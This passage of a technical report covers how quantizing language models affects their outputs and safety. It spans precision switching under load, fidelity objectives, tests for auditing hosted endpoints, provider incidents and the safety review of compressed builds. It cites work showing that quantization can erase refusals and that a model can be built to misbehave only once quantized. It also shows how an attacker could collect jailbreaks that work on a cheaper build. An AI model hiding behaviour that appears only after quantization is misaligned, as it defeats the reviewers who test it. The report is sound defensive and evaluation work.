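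Rounding can also partly undo deliberate edits to a model's weights. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested a copy of Qwen3-4B that had been edited to remove its refusals. Quantizing it to 4 bits partly restored its internal recognition of danger, but the quantized copy still gave harmful replies to 87.5% of dangerous requests. Quantization can also restore knowledge that a developer has tried to remove through unlearning. Egashira and colleagues, whose work Kaya cites, showed that someone can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only once quantized.

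## Service-level objectives and the build that is served

A refusal test or flip count applies only to the build tested, and a hosted service may later switch to another. Operators manage the service to meet speed and availability targets, which don't measure changes in its answers. Some serving systems lower weight precision during heavy traffic to meet speed targets, so output drift can vary with the time of day.

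### Targets for speed

A service-level indicator is a measured quantity, such as the share of requests whose reply begins within 200 milliseconds. A service-level objective is a target for that indicator, such as 99% of requests over 30 days. A service-level agreement is a contract that attaches a penalty to a missed target, such as a refund if the share falls below 98%. The error budget is the amount of failure the objective allows. If the service receives 10 million requests in those 30 days, a 99% objective allows 100,000 late replies. An operator who has used only half of that budget can risk an update that might delay more replies.

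The usual indicators for language models are the time to first token, or how long the user waits for the reply to begin, and the time per output token, or the average interval between tokens after that. *NestedFP* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) gives standard limits for interactive use of 200 milliseconds for the first and 33.3 milliseconds (30 tokens per second) for the second. Limits vary by application. According to *AdaServe* (Li, Oliaro and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot only has to write slightly faster than people read, or about 10 tokens per second, while a coding assistant should produce tens of tokens in under 400 milliseconds.

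Operators also track tail percentiles, because an average can hide the slowest requests. If 98 requests take 20 milliseconds per token and two take 500, the average is 29.6 milliseconds, which is within the limit, but the 99th percentile is 500 milliseconds.

*Nitsum* (2026) defines goodput as the number of requests per second that meet the latency limits for both the first token and later ones. If a server finishes 100 requests per second and 80 of them meet both limits, its goodput is 80 requests per second. The industry benchmark MLPerf similarly counts throughput only if the system meets its latency limits, as *FLYING SERVING* (2026) explains.

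None of these indicators depends on the content of the reply. Suppose a host replaces a 16-bit model with a faster build that changes 5% of the answers. The first token arrives sooner, tail latency falls and goodput rises, so every indicator improves.

The indicators can improve while users wait longer. Plain 4-bit rounding made the reasoning of Qwen3-30B 43% longer. If the 16-bit model writes 10,000 tokens at 33 milliseconds each and the 4-bit build writes 14,300 at 25 milliseconds each, the wait grows from 330 to 358 seconds, although the time per token falls by about a quarter. The time to first token doesn't reflect the longer wait either if it counts the first token of hidden reasoning. In Token Arena, their benchmark of hosted endpoints, Gao and colleagues therefore also measure the time to the first visible token, which can differ from the time to first token by tens of seconds.

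### Lowering precision when load rises

Traffic can change faster than an operator can add machines. In a Microsoft Azure trace that Lee and colleagues analysed, the rate ranged from 17 to 98 requests per second within one hour, and from 31 to 98 within one minute. Automatic scaling works over minutes to hours, while a switch from FP16 to FP8 can take effect at the next token.

Keeping an FP16 and an FP8 copy in memory would take 50% more space than the FP16 copy alone, so NestedFP stores one copy that works as both. FP16 uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the mantissa (the digits of the number). In weights no larger than 1.75, the first exponent bit is always zero, so the software can leave it out and use the space for something else. It splits each weight into two bytes:

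1. The upper byte holds the sign, the other four exponent bits and the mantissa rounded to three bits. This is a complete FP8 number.
2. The lower byte holds the last eight mantissa bits. One of them repeats a bit of the upper byte, which lets the software detect and undo the rounding.

For example, a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.3125 in FP8 mode, which reads only the upper byte. FP16 mode reads both bytes and recovers the original value exactly. Layers with larger weights always run in FP16, but only one of the four models Lee and colleagues tested had such layers. FP16 mode was on average 3.9% slower than an ordinary FP16 model, and FP8 mode raised throughput by up to 1.55 times.

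Lee and colleagues tested switching between FP16 and FP8 with Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU, using 60 seconds of the Azure trace scaled down to an average of about five requests per second. FP16 alone exceeded the limit of 33 milliseconds per token for 19 seconds, and FP8 alone exceeded it for 8 seconds. Switching did as well as FP8 while running in FP16 for more than 68% of the time.

NestedFP argues that a slight loss of accuracy is preferable to missing service-level targets. In its tests of ordinary FP8, 11 of 12 scores fell, by 0.2 to 0.84 points. It reports accuracy but not how many answers flipped. In Kübler and colleagues' tests, quantizing weights and activations to FP8 flipped 8.71% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, though accuracy barely changed. NestedFP uses a simpler FP8 scaling than most, so its flip rate may differ.

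*Efficient and Workload-Aware LLM Serving via Runtime Layer Swapping* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes MorphServe, a system that swaps individual layers instead of the whole model. Before deployment, MorphServe ranks the layers by how much quantizing each one changes the output. When it detects signs of overload at run time, such as a key-value cache that is more than 85% full or a queue that delays requests by more than 100 milliseconds, it overwrites the least sensitive layers with 4-bit versions. In Llama 2 7B, each swap takes about 6 milliseconds, overlaps with the model's normal work and shrinks a layer from 0.4 GB to 0.1 GB. The freed memory holds more cache, so waiting requests can start.

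MorphServe reduced missed targets by 92.45% on average compared with full-precision serving. It keeps the conversation's existing cache when it swaps a layer, so a reply can begin at full precision, continue with some 4-bit layers and end at full precision again. Su and colleagues present this as an advantage because the 4-bit layers degrade only some of the tokens. But no single build produces such a reply, so replaying it exactly would require a log of which layers were in 4 bits at each token.

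Several systems from 2026 extend the idea, and they differ in whose requests get the coarser weights:

- Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PagedWeight*, lower the precision of a mixture-of-experts model as its cache fills. The planner protects the experts that get the most traffic and makes one plan for the whole batch, so the precision behind a reply depends on what other users are asking. If rarely used experts specialise in rare languages or topics, users of those would lose the most, but the evaluation covers only standard English-language tests.
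- *The Price of Precision* (2026) lowers precision as a conversation gets longer. Its schedule exceeded a limit of 60 milliseconds on 1 of 1,536 steps, compared with 18 for fixed 6-bit weights. But its average step was slower, and its outputs were farther from the 8-bit reference.
- *From Tokens to Energy Flexibility* (2026) proposes lowering precision when electricity is expensive. Customers in the cheapest tier get 8-bit weights by default, and the middle tier joins them when prices rise.
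- *AutoEMatic* (2026) adjusts precision to the numerical demands of each prompt, layer and phase of generation, so it isn't primarily a response to load.

Serving each customer tier at its own precision would be easier if one batch could mix precisions. *ApexQuant* (2026) stores weights in a nested form, so that reading more of the same data gives a more precise weight. The nested form took 6.09 bits per weight, compared with 10.16 for separate copies, and ran 1.56 times as fast. The timing covered only matrix multiplications with random weights, so the gain in a full service could be smaller.

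Operators can also handle load without lowering precision. AdaServe uses speculative decoding, drafting more tokens for the requests with the tightest limits. The best competing system missed up to 4.3 times as many targets. *Nitsum* and *FLYING SERVING* change how they divide the model or the requests among GPUs. That changes the order of the arithmetic, so outputs still drift, but probably less than they do at lower precision. In Kübler and colleagues' tests, changing the number of GPUs flipped about a quarter as many answers as FP8 did.

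All of these are research systems or proposals. Outsiders can't easily tell whether commercial hosts vary precision with load, because a host could do so without changing the model's name, its price or its declared speed.

### Drift at peak hours

When a service lowers its precision under heavy load, the average flip rate can be wrong for almost every user. Suppose a service runs in FP8 32% of the time, as in Lee and colleagues' test, and FP8 changes 1% of answers. Averaged over time, 0.32% of answers change. But people who use the service only at peak times, such as those who work during the busiest hours every day, see 1% of their answers change, and people who use it only at other times see no change.

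Even the average is too low if it is weighted by time instead of by requests, because more requests arrive at peak times. The FP8 periods are 32% of the time, but if the load averages 9 requests per second during them and 5.05 overall, they contain $0.32 \times 9 / 5.05$, or 57%, of the requests. The average over requests is then 0.57%.

If a service lowers precision under load, the same prompt can also get different answers at noon and at midnight. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared greedy answers to 100 school mathematics problems under FP8 and BF16, and the texts diverged on 70% of them. Many such pairs would still reach the same result. But a customer who runs regression tests at night, when load is low, would be testing the 16-bit model, while most of the customer's users might get the FP8 one. Safety tests have the same problem: if a service drops to 4 bits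 at peak, a refusal rate measured at a quiet time is weak evidence of the rate at busy times.

### Writing a fidelity objective

A fidelity objective limits output drift in the same way that a latency objective limits response time. Most existing safeguards concern accuracy instead. *RequestRouter* (2026), which sends requests to different serving modes to save energy, allows a mode only if no benchmark score falls more than 1.5 points below FP16. Checking the worst benchmark is better than checking the average, and this rule rejects always using 4-bit GPTQ, which loses 3.67 points on one test. But each benchmark has only 300 questions. If a mode flips 30 answers between right and wrong, chance alone moves the score by about $\sqrt{30}/300$, or 1.8 points, so the rule could reject a harmless mode or admit a harmful one.

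A usable fidelity objective has to specify five things:

- **The reference.** This is normally the released checkpoint, run on a fixed version of the serving software.
- **The prompts.** A fixed set makes results comparable over time, but a host could tune its service to it. A random sample of real requests shows what users get.
- **The metric.** Changed decisions suit classification, and total variation suits free text better than KL divergence does.
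- **The window.** The limit should hold in each hour, not just over a month.
- **The worst slice.** It should also hold for each group that might get different treatment, such as a price tier, a language or users with long conversations.

The window matters because operators can use up an error budget at any time within it. Suppose a service makes a million decisions in a month and may change 0.5% of them, or 5,000. If traffic is constant, running FP8 for 32% of the time at a 1% flip rate changes 3,200 decisions. The operator could use the remaining 1,800 to run at even lower precision in the same busy hours and still meet the monthly objective. A limit of 1% in every hour would prevent this further drop in precision.

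To measure such an indicator, an operator could save a random sample of requests with the decisions that users received, and rerun the requests on the reference model at night, when GPUs are idle. For long replies, the comparison should use teacher forcing. The operator would also need a null comparison between the reference model under light load and the same model under heavy load.

Short windows need fairly large samples. If none of 300 sampled decisions has changed, the true rate of change is below 1% with 95% confidence. If the true rate is exactly 1%, an hourly sample of 300 contains three changes on average, but on more than half of days at least one hour will have seven or more by chance. Treating every such hour as a failure would cause frequent false alarms, so the objective should use larger samples or require several bad hours in a row.

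Wei and Liu (2026), in *Pricing the Risk of Runtime Compression*, propose giving each request its own budget. They object that systems which adapt precision to load offer no guarantee about the resulting risk. Their software controls only the key-value cache. Before it stores new entries, it estimates how much loss compressing them could cause and adds this to the request's account. If the account would exceed its budget, the software stores the entries exactly. If $L_s$ is the loss at step $s$ and $B_t$ the budget up to step $t$, the proof guarantees that

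$$\Pr\Big(\exists\, t \le T : \sum_{s \le t} L_s > B_t\Big) \le \delta,$$

so the total loss ever exceeds the budget with probability at most $\delta$. The guarantee holds throughout the reply, however long it gets, as long as the software makes each decision before it knows the loss. In a test with settings fixed in advance, the software stored 14% of entries exactly, compared with 30% under an older accounting rule, and the checks added 3.8% to the running time.

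The account limits a loss computed inside the cache. That loss differs from the measured change in the model's output by a factor of about a thousand, so the limit is not yet a guarantee about the model's answers. Wei and Liu attribute the gap to the threshold they chose. A stricter threshold could narrow it but would require storing more entries exactly.

### What buyers can check

Customers of a hosted model can't inspect the weights, so they depend on labels and tests. Labels are often missing, as Parikh's survey of OpenRouter found. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) list 37 OpenRouter endpoints for two newer models. Of these, 15 are labelled FP8, 8 FP4 and 4 a 16-bit format, while 10 have no precision label. A label also covers only the weights, so customers can't tell from it what precision the cache uses or whether the precision of the weights or cache changes with load.

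Token Arena gives each endpoint a fidelity score. Gao and colleagues send 1,024 fixed prompts to the endpoint and to a reference, normally the developer's own service, and compare the next-token distributions:

$$F = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{sym}}}{Z}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{sym}}$ is a version of KL divergence that treats both endpoints alike and $Z$ is a scaling constant. A score of at least 99.5 earns the flag "faithful", 95 to 99.5 means "drifted", and anything lower means "quantized or modified". The scale depends on $Z$, so a score of 92 doesn't mean that 92% of answers match.

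The six FP8 endpoints for gpt-oss-120b average 92.1, which puts them in the lowest class. They also scored 5.5 points lower than the BF16 endpoints on MATH-500 and 9 points lower on AIME. These losses are much larger than those Kübler and colleagues measured for FP8, but AIME has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems per endpoint. Gao and colleagues also give two different figures for the largest AIME gap between endpoints, 9.5 and 12.5 points. The flag "quantized" would also fit the reference endpoint, since OpenAI released this model's expert weights in 4 bits.

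The comparison also needs token probabilities, which many hosts don't return. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) showed how to test a service using only its text. The tester samples several completions of each prompt from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then counts the character positions at which pairs of completions match. If both sources are the same model, a mixed pair should match as often as a pair from one source. Suppose two reference completions match at 20 positions on average, two from the service match at 24, and a mixed pair matches at 19. The test statistic is $20 + 24 - 2 \times 19 = 6$, where identical models would give about zero. Shuffling the completions between the two groups many times shows how large a value chance can produce.

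The test detected changes such as quantization and watermarking 77.4% of the time in the median case, using an average of 10 completions per prompt on 20 to 25 prompts. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 endpoints serving Llama models from nine hosts, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the hosts disclosed optimizations that change outputs. One of them, Together AI, had disclosed quantization but passed every test, so a pass doesn't prove that the weights are unmodified. (The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.) A failure doesn't reveal the cause, because different sampling settings can look like different weights.

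Newer tests address hosts that use a substitute model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses ordinary prompts, so that a dishonest host can't recognise the test and answer it with the genuine model. For each prompt, it ranks the service's reply among replies from a trusted copy of the model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. One experiment mixed replies from a 4-bit version of Gemma-2-9b with replies from the original.

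Mei and colleagues point out that honest hosts also differ in temperature, penalties for repetition and hidden system prompts. Their test runs the claimed model locally on each reply and computes

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}},$$

where $s_t$ measures how surprising token $t$ is to the model, $H_t$ is the surprise the model expects on average and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance. If a reply's total surprise is 85 where the model expects 50 with a standard deviation of 10, its $z$ is 3.5. The test first adjusts the temperature so that typical replies score near zero, then counts those above 3. It flags the service if the count is higher than honest settings would usually produce.

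When other models answered 10% of 200 requests, the newer test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged ordinary endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. After Mei and colleagues recalibrated the two older tests to accept the same range of honest settings, neither detected any of the substitutions in the matched comparison.

But this tolerance makes the test unreliable for finding compressed builds. Mei and colleagues deliberately count FP8 and INT4 weights as honest. On short replies, the test flagged the FP4 endpoints in no more than 1.3% of audits. On long replies, it never flagged the three FP4 endpoints for Qwen, and it flagged the five for Gemma in 2.3% to 52.5% of audits. Four of those five also did not apply the requested temperature. A buyer who objects to quantization has to leave it out of the list of honest settings. The test then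 needs more samples, because it has to detect a smaller difference than a swap of models would produce.

A buyer can test whether precision changes with load by comparing an endpoint with itself at different hours, which doesn't require the original weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method cheap enough for this, which requests a single token many times and tests whether the average log-probabilities have changed. It can detect one step of further training and costs a thousandth as much as earlier audits, but it works only where the host returns log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also aims to detect changes, including quantization, with few queries.

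A difference between noon and midnight would not prove that the host had changed the precision, because batch size also affects the probabilities. The buyer would need to measure that effect, for example by running the same model at several batch sizes. A test at one quiet hour proves even less. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns that passing an equality test doesn't guarantee that the model is being served faithfully, because the result applies only to the samples tested.

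Developers have an advantage over buyers because they can compare a hosted model with their own trusted service. Moonshot AI, for example, publishes a tool that compares the tool calls of third-party hosts of its Kimi K2 models with those of its own service. Checking tool calls is sensible because compression can multiply failed calls while an agent's task score stays almost the same.

### Provider statements and incidents

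Anthropic has made the clearest public statement about load and quality. In August and September 2025, users complained that its Claude models had become worse, and many suspected that the company was deliberately economizing. Anthropic wrote in its postmortem, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load" (quoted in Willison, 2025). InfoQ (2025) reports that three infrastructure bugs, not heavy demand, caused the problems.

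*Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* describes three faults. A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. A misconfiguration corrupted outputs of three models for between four days and just over a week. A compiler fault affected how Haiku 3.5 chose its tokens for almost two weeks. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's internal checks missed these problems at first, and that the company identified them only after many users had complained. Anthropic had found the causes and put mitigations in place by 12 September, according to its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025).

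The statement rules out lowering quality on purpose, but it doesn't mention precision. A host that considered FP8 lossless could make the same statement while switching to FP8 at peak times. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this. To address drift, a host would have to state that it serves the same weights at the same precision at all hours, or publish how far its outputs drift when it doesn't.

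A later incident had nothing to do with compression but began with attempts to save time. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from spring 2026 about its coding agent to three changes:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort because long reasoning made the program seem frozen. Its own tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. It reversed the change on 7 April.
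- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from idle sessions so that they would resume faster. A bug deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful. The company fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to write less. Several weeks of tests had shown no loss, but a broader set later included one evaluation with a drop of 3%. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

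The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline. Neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Anthropic says its underlying model service was unaffected. For changes that might lower quality, it now plans a longer trial period, a wider set of tests and a gradual release. It also plans to have more of its staff use the exact version of Claude Code that customers get.

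## Safety review of a compressed build

The reviewer of a compressed build must decide which of the developer's safety findings still hold. Findings that the model lacks a dangerous ability mostly do, because compression seldom adds abilities. Findings about behaviour, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests, are less likely to hold, because small errors in the weights can change how the model behaves.

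### The case for inheriting evidence

Suppose a developer has found that its model can't help a beginner make a biological weapon. A 4-bit copy of that model has the same training and slightly noisier weights. Rounding errors are very unlikely to supply the missing knowledge, so the original model's result is a reasonable upper limit on how much the copy could help.

This argument works only if the developer measured the model's abilities separately from its tendency to refuse. A model that refuses most test questions will seem incapable, and a compressed build that refuses less often could then seem to have gained an ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses this by requiring capability tests on a version of the model with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals".

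Some safeguards, such as a filter that checks every request and reply, are separate from the main model's weights, so compressing the model doesn't alter them. For such a filter, the reviewer has to check only that nobody has compressed it too and that it doesn't depend on the main model's activations.

Full testing of every build would also be slow. In the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. One open model can appear at a dozen compression levels. At 20 days each, evaluating them one after another would take 240 business days, or about a year.

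### The case for testing each build

Compression can weaken a model's refusals while its measured text quality holds up. In Kadadekar's audit, this happened in nine builds, whose refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points. If the reference model has a dangerous ability and is safe only because it refuses to use it, an upper limit on the build's ability does not make the build safe.

Compression can help an attacker even when it leaves the overall rate of harmful replies unchanged. Suppose the reference model refuses 1,000 known jailbreaks, and the compressed build complies with 10 of them but refuses 10 other harmful requests that the reference model fulfills. An attacker can try all 1,000 prompts, keep the 10 that work and share them.

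Compression can also make a model more useful to an attacker, even if each attempt at a harmful task is less likely to succeed, because cheaper runs allow more attempts. If the original model succeeds 10% of the time and an attacker can afford five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 41%. If the compressed build costs half as much to run and succeeds 9% of the time, the attacker can afford ten attempts, and the chance rises to 61%.

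Egashira and colleagues showed that someone can design a model to misbehave only once it is quantized, so an unknown publisher could deliberately mislead reviewers who test only the unquantized version.

### Triage, then direct tests

A middle position is to carry over capability findings from the original model, with some allowance for each attempt taking less compute, and to test behaviour directly on every build. Reviewers can decide how much testing each build gets using facts that are easy to collect, such as the number of bits per weight, whether the cache is also compressed, and how far outputs drift on ordinary text. A build with 8-bit weights and an uncompressed cache might get a basic set of tests, while a 4-bit build with a compressed cache might get a larger set with many more jailbreaks.

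Triage shouldn't exempt a build from direct tests entirely, because no low-compute measurement has yet proved reliable at finding the builds that lose refusals. The refusal-template screen, for example, needs recalibration for new models. Direct tests also take fairly little compute. Running 700 prompts on two models, with 300-token replies, generates 420,000 tokens. Checking the labels by hand probably costs more than generating the replies.

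### The European Union's code

Companies can sign the EU code to show that they meet their legal duties. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, so an operator who compresses a small open model is probably outside its scope. The chapter doesn't mention compression, quantization or pruning, so its effect on a compressed build depends on more general terms.

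The first is "model", which in risk assessments covers all the versions that together create the risk, including widely used ones. A 4-bit build that most customers receive would count. The provider's safety report to the EU's AI Office must describe the versions on the market, including "differences in systemic risk mitigations and systemic risks".

Providers must update that report if their argument that the risks are acceptable "has been materially undermined", for example because the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have changed or will change materially". Propensities are behavioural tendencies, and affordances include the tools and computing power available to the model. If a provider's deliberate change triggers an update, the provider must complete a full risk assessment "before the change is made available on the market".

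Compression is a deliberate change, so the remaining question is whether its effects are material. Samwald and colleagues give no numerical threshold. If a compressed build refuses far fewer requests, that would plausibly count as a change in propensity, even if the build has no new abilities. Samwald and colleagues also list increased computing power at run time as a possible material change, which is relevant if a cheaper build lets users make many more attempts.

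A provider can avoid some of the work if the build qualifies as a "similarly safe or safer model" than one it has already assessed. Three conditions apply:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the build could cause the harm in question.
- The build's scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
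- There are "no known differences" in characteristics such as safety mitigations that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

A build that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluation. It also doesn't require published summaries, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Compressed builds usually pass the benchmark condition easily, because they score the same as the reference model or lower. A build whose refusal rate had fallen by 20 points could pass it too. The third condition should rule out such a build, but only if someone has measured its refusals, so the word "known" gives a provider some reason not to measure them. Published evidence that 4-bit builds can lose refusals makes the loss foreseeable, which weakens that excuse.

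The code doesn't require providers to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate", but they must define trigger points for lighter tests between full assessments. They must also list conditions under which their safety argument would stop holding. A provider could make any change in weight or cache precision a trigger for the lighter tests, and list a shift in refusals beyond a stated size as one of the conditions that would end the safety argument.

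### Aviation and medical devices

Regulators of aircraft and medical devices handle planned changes to a trained model more directly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning treats optimization after training, including pruning and quantization, as a step that can change the model's behaviour. Applicants document the optimization and assess its effects.

In the United States, a medical device maker can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration. The plan describes intended changes to the device's AI software, how the maker will test them and what risks they carry. Once the agency authorizes the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each. A similar plan for a language model could specify which number formats the operator may use and which tests each build must pass.

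### Company frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks mainly concern new dangerous abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the model evaluator METR, found that every policy it studied relied on capability thresholds. A model doesn't become more capable when it stops refusing harmful requests, so a compressed build could become less safe without crossing any threshold.

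A footnote in OpenAI's framework covers models that the company distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from a model below its "High" capability threshold. These models "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. OpenAI thus presumes that the derived model is as safe as the original, which is sensible when the original is safe because it lacks the relevant abilities.

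The footnote doesn't apply to models at or above that threshold, which are the ones that depend on safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes Astra as the first model to meet the company's higher "Critical" threshold, for cybersecurity. The footnote is therefore no basis for presuming that a quantized copy of Astra is safe.

For a copy like that, the more important rule in OpenAI's framework covers significant changes in deployment conditions that make an existing report on capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". Its examples are enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding significant features. OpenAI doesn't list quantization, but if a safeguards report relies on the model's refusals and a compressed copy refuses less, the report arguably no longer applies. An internal group of company leaders decides unclear cases.

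These rules may soon change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) doesn't mention compression. The company publishes a risk report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. Between reports, it analyses newly deployed models that are "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed publicly. A compressed copy would almost never meet that test. In the regular reports, the company expects to analyse similar models together, "with appropriate justification for any such groupings". Paired test results would be a good justification for grouping a build with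 its reference model, but the policy doesn't specify what evidence is enough.

Anthropic also commits to keeping its practices in line with the safeguards described in a risk report, or to reporting noteworthy changes. If a report lists a model's refusals as a safeguard, switching to a build that refuses much less often would seem to be a noteworthy change.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has been at version 3.0 since 22 September 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). The framework is also organized around capability levels, so a compressed build with no new abilities probably wouldn't trigger a fresh assessment on that basis alone.

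### A review procedure

A reviewer can test the behaviour of a build in seven steps:

1. Record exactly what will run. This includes a checksum of the weights file (a short code that changes if the file does), the precision of the cache, the version of the serving software, the GPU type, the prompt template and the sampling settings. If a service lowers its precision under load, each precision it uses is a separate build.
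2. Send the same prompts to the reference model and the build, with the same template and settings, and label every reply.
3. Add a null comparison. For example, run the reference model again at a different batch size and count how many labels change.
4. Test each safety behaviour separately. Refusal, over-refusal, resistance to jailbreaks, bias and truthfulness can all move in different directions, and agents also need tests of their tool calls.
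5. Choose the largest tolerable shift for each behaviour before seeing any results.
6. Check the judge against people. They should label a random sample of replies without knowing which model wrote each one, plus extra replies from prompts where the judge's label changed.
7. Repeat the tests after any change of number format, serving software or kernel (the GPU routine that does the arithmetic).

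The reference model should run in the same serving software as the build where possible. Otherwise a difference in prompt formatting can look like damage from rounding, which may have happened in Kadadekar's audit. Running the reference model in the software the developer used is also useful for checking that the reviewer's setup reproduces the published safety results.

The tolerable shift should depend on how severe the harm is. If a service receives 10,000 harmful requests a day, a rise of 3 percentage points in the rate of harmful replies means 300 more of them a day. That might be acceptable for mild insults but not for instructions that could kill someone. Choosing the limit after testing makes it too easy to pick one that the build already meets.

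Using human labels instead of an automatic judge can change the conclusion. In Kaya's test of Qwen2.5-3B, the shift was about three times as large with human labels. For Samwald and colleagues, the signs of a sound evaluation include blinding, agreement between annotators, adequate sample sizes, statistical power and repeated runs under different conditions.

A compressed build needs retesting after a software change because the same weights can behave differently with another engine or cache format. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, lost about four times as many refusals with one FP8 cache format as with another. If an operator tested the safer format and then switched to the other, the test results would not apply to the deployed build.

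A fixed set of prompts can miss inputs on which a build fails. Differential testing, a software engineering technique, searches for inputs on which two programs disagree. CompD, a 2024 method of this kind, finds inputs on which a compressed model deviates from the original. In a safety review, a search could start from harmful requests and reword them repeatedly, keeping the wordings that bring the build closer to complying while the reference model still refuses. The results help find weaknesses, but they can't be used to estimate how often the build fails on ordinary traffic, because the search selects for failures.

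### How many prompts a review needs

The number of prompts needed depends on how many labels change and how small a shift the reviewer wants to detect. In a paired test, each prompt scores +1 if the reply became harmful, −1 if it stopped being harmful and 0 if its label stayed the same. If a share $p$ of labels change, the standard error of the average score over $n$ prompts is about $\sqrt{p/n}$.

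To detect a shift $d$ in 80% of reviews, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, the shift has to be about $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,p}{d^2}.$$

If 8% of labels change, detecting a shift of 3 points requires $7.85 \times 0.08 / 0.03^2$, or about 700 prompts. Detecting a shift of 1 point, which is one third as large, requires nine times as many, or about 6,300.

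| Share of labels that change | 3-point shift | 2-point shift | 1-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 350 | 780 | 3,100 |
| 8% | 700 | 1,600 | 6,300 |
| 16% | 1,400 | 3,100 | 12,600 |

With 700 prompts, about 56 labels change. If the true rate of harmful replies rises by 3 percentage points, on average about 38 or 39 replies become harmful and 17 or 18 stop being harmful. The result is statistically significant if at least 36 of the 56 changes are in the same direction.

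The reviewer has to estimate the share of changed labels before the main test, for example from a pilot with 100 prompts. If the estimate is too low, the main test will have too few prompts. In Kaya's test of Qwen2.5-3B, the label changed on 101 of 562 requests, or 18%. At that rate, 562 requests give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 5 percentage points, while a 3-point shift would need nearly 1,600.

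A build passes only if the whole confidence interval for the shift falls within the reviewer's limit, as in equivalence testing. A non-significant result isn't enough. Suppose that, of the 56 changed labels, 33 became harmful and 23 became harmless. The estimated shift is 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 3.5. This doesn't show that the build is worse, but it also doesn't rule out the 3-point shift that the reviewer decided not to tolerate. If the changes had split evenly, the interval would have been ±2.1 points and the build would have passed.

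Mistakes by the judge further increase the number of prompts needed. If they reduce the measured shift by a quarter, a true shift of 3 points appears as 2.25. Detecting that takes about 1,240 prompts instead of 700, even if the mistakes don't increase the share of changed labels.

If a review checks six behaviours with independent tests at the 5% level, a harmless build has a 26% chance of failing at least one. Dividing the 5% among the six tests brings the overall risk back to about 5%, but each test then needs about 1,080 prompts to detect a 3-point shift. The prompts should also be different requests. The answers to ten rewordings of the same question tend to flip together, so they provide less information than the answers to ten separate questions.

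### Repairing a build that fails

If a build fails the review, the simplest remedies are to use more bits or a different quantizer. If neither is practical, repair methods can be applied before, during or after compression.

A developer can train a model for the low precision at which it will run. DeepSeek, for example, post-trained V4 with the rounded FP4 weights that it later deployed. A safety test of that model applies to the weights that users get, so reviewers don't have to rely on tests of a higher-precision version. This training requires the developer's data and computing power, and the test results may no longer apply if someone compresses the released model further.

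Another option is to make refusal sturdier before compression. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, add a short stage after ordinary safety training. Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights $\theta$, whatever happens nearby. Two models can therefore have the same loss on safety data even though small errors in the weights would ruin one and barely affect the other. The added stage picks a random direction $v$, measures the loss $f$ a small step $\beta$ away on either side, and estimates the slope as

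$$g = \frac{f(\theta + \beta v) - f(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\,v.$$

If the losses are 0.5 and 0.3 with a step of 0.1, the slope along $v$ is 1, so the update moves the weights in the direction opposite to $v$. Because every measurement uses disturbed weights, repeated steps lower the average loss near the model's current weights. This method is slower than ordinary training, so the researchers use it only for a few final steps. They also restrict it to the layers where random noise or quantization raises the safety loss most.

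Liu and colleagues prove that one sufficiently small step reduces the expected damage from random errors if the loss is smooth and ordinary training has fully converged. In practice, training rarely converges fully. The proof also concerns an average over many random errors, while a build contains one fixed rounding error. Kaya's experiments showed that a single error can change refusal behavior even when the average effect is close to zero. A more robust reference model should make such changes smaller, but builds made from it still need testing.

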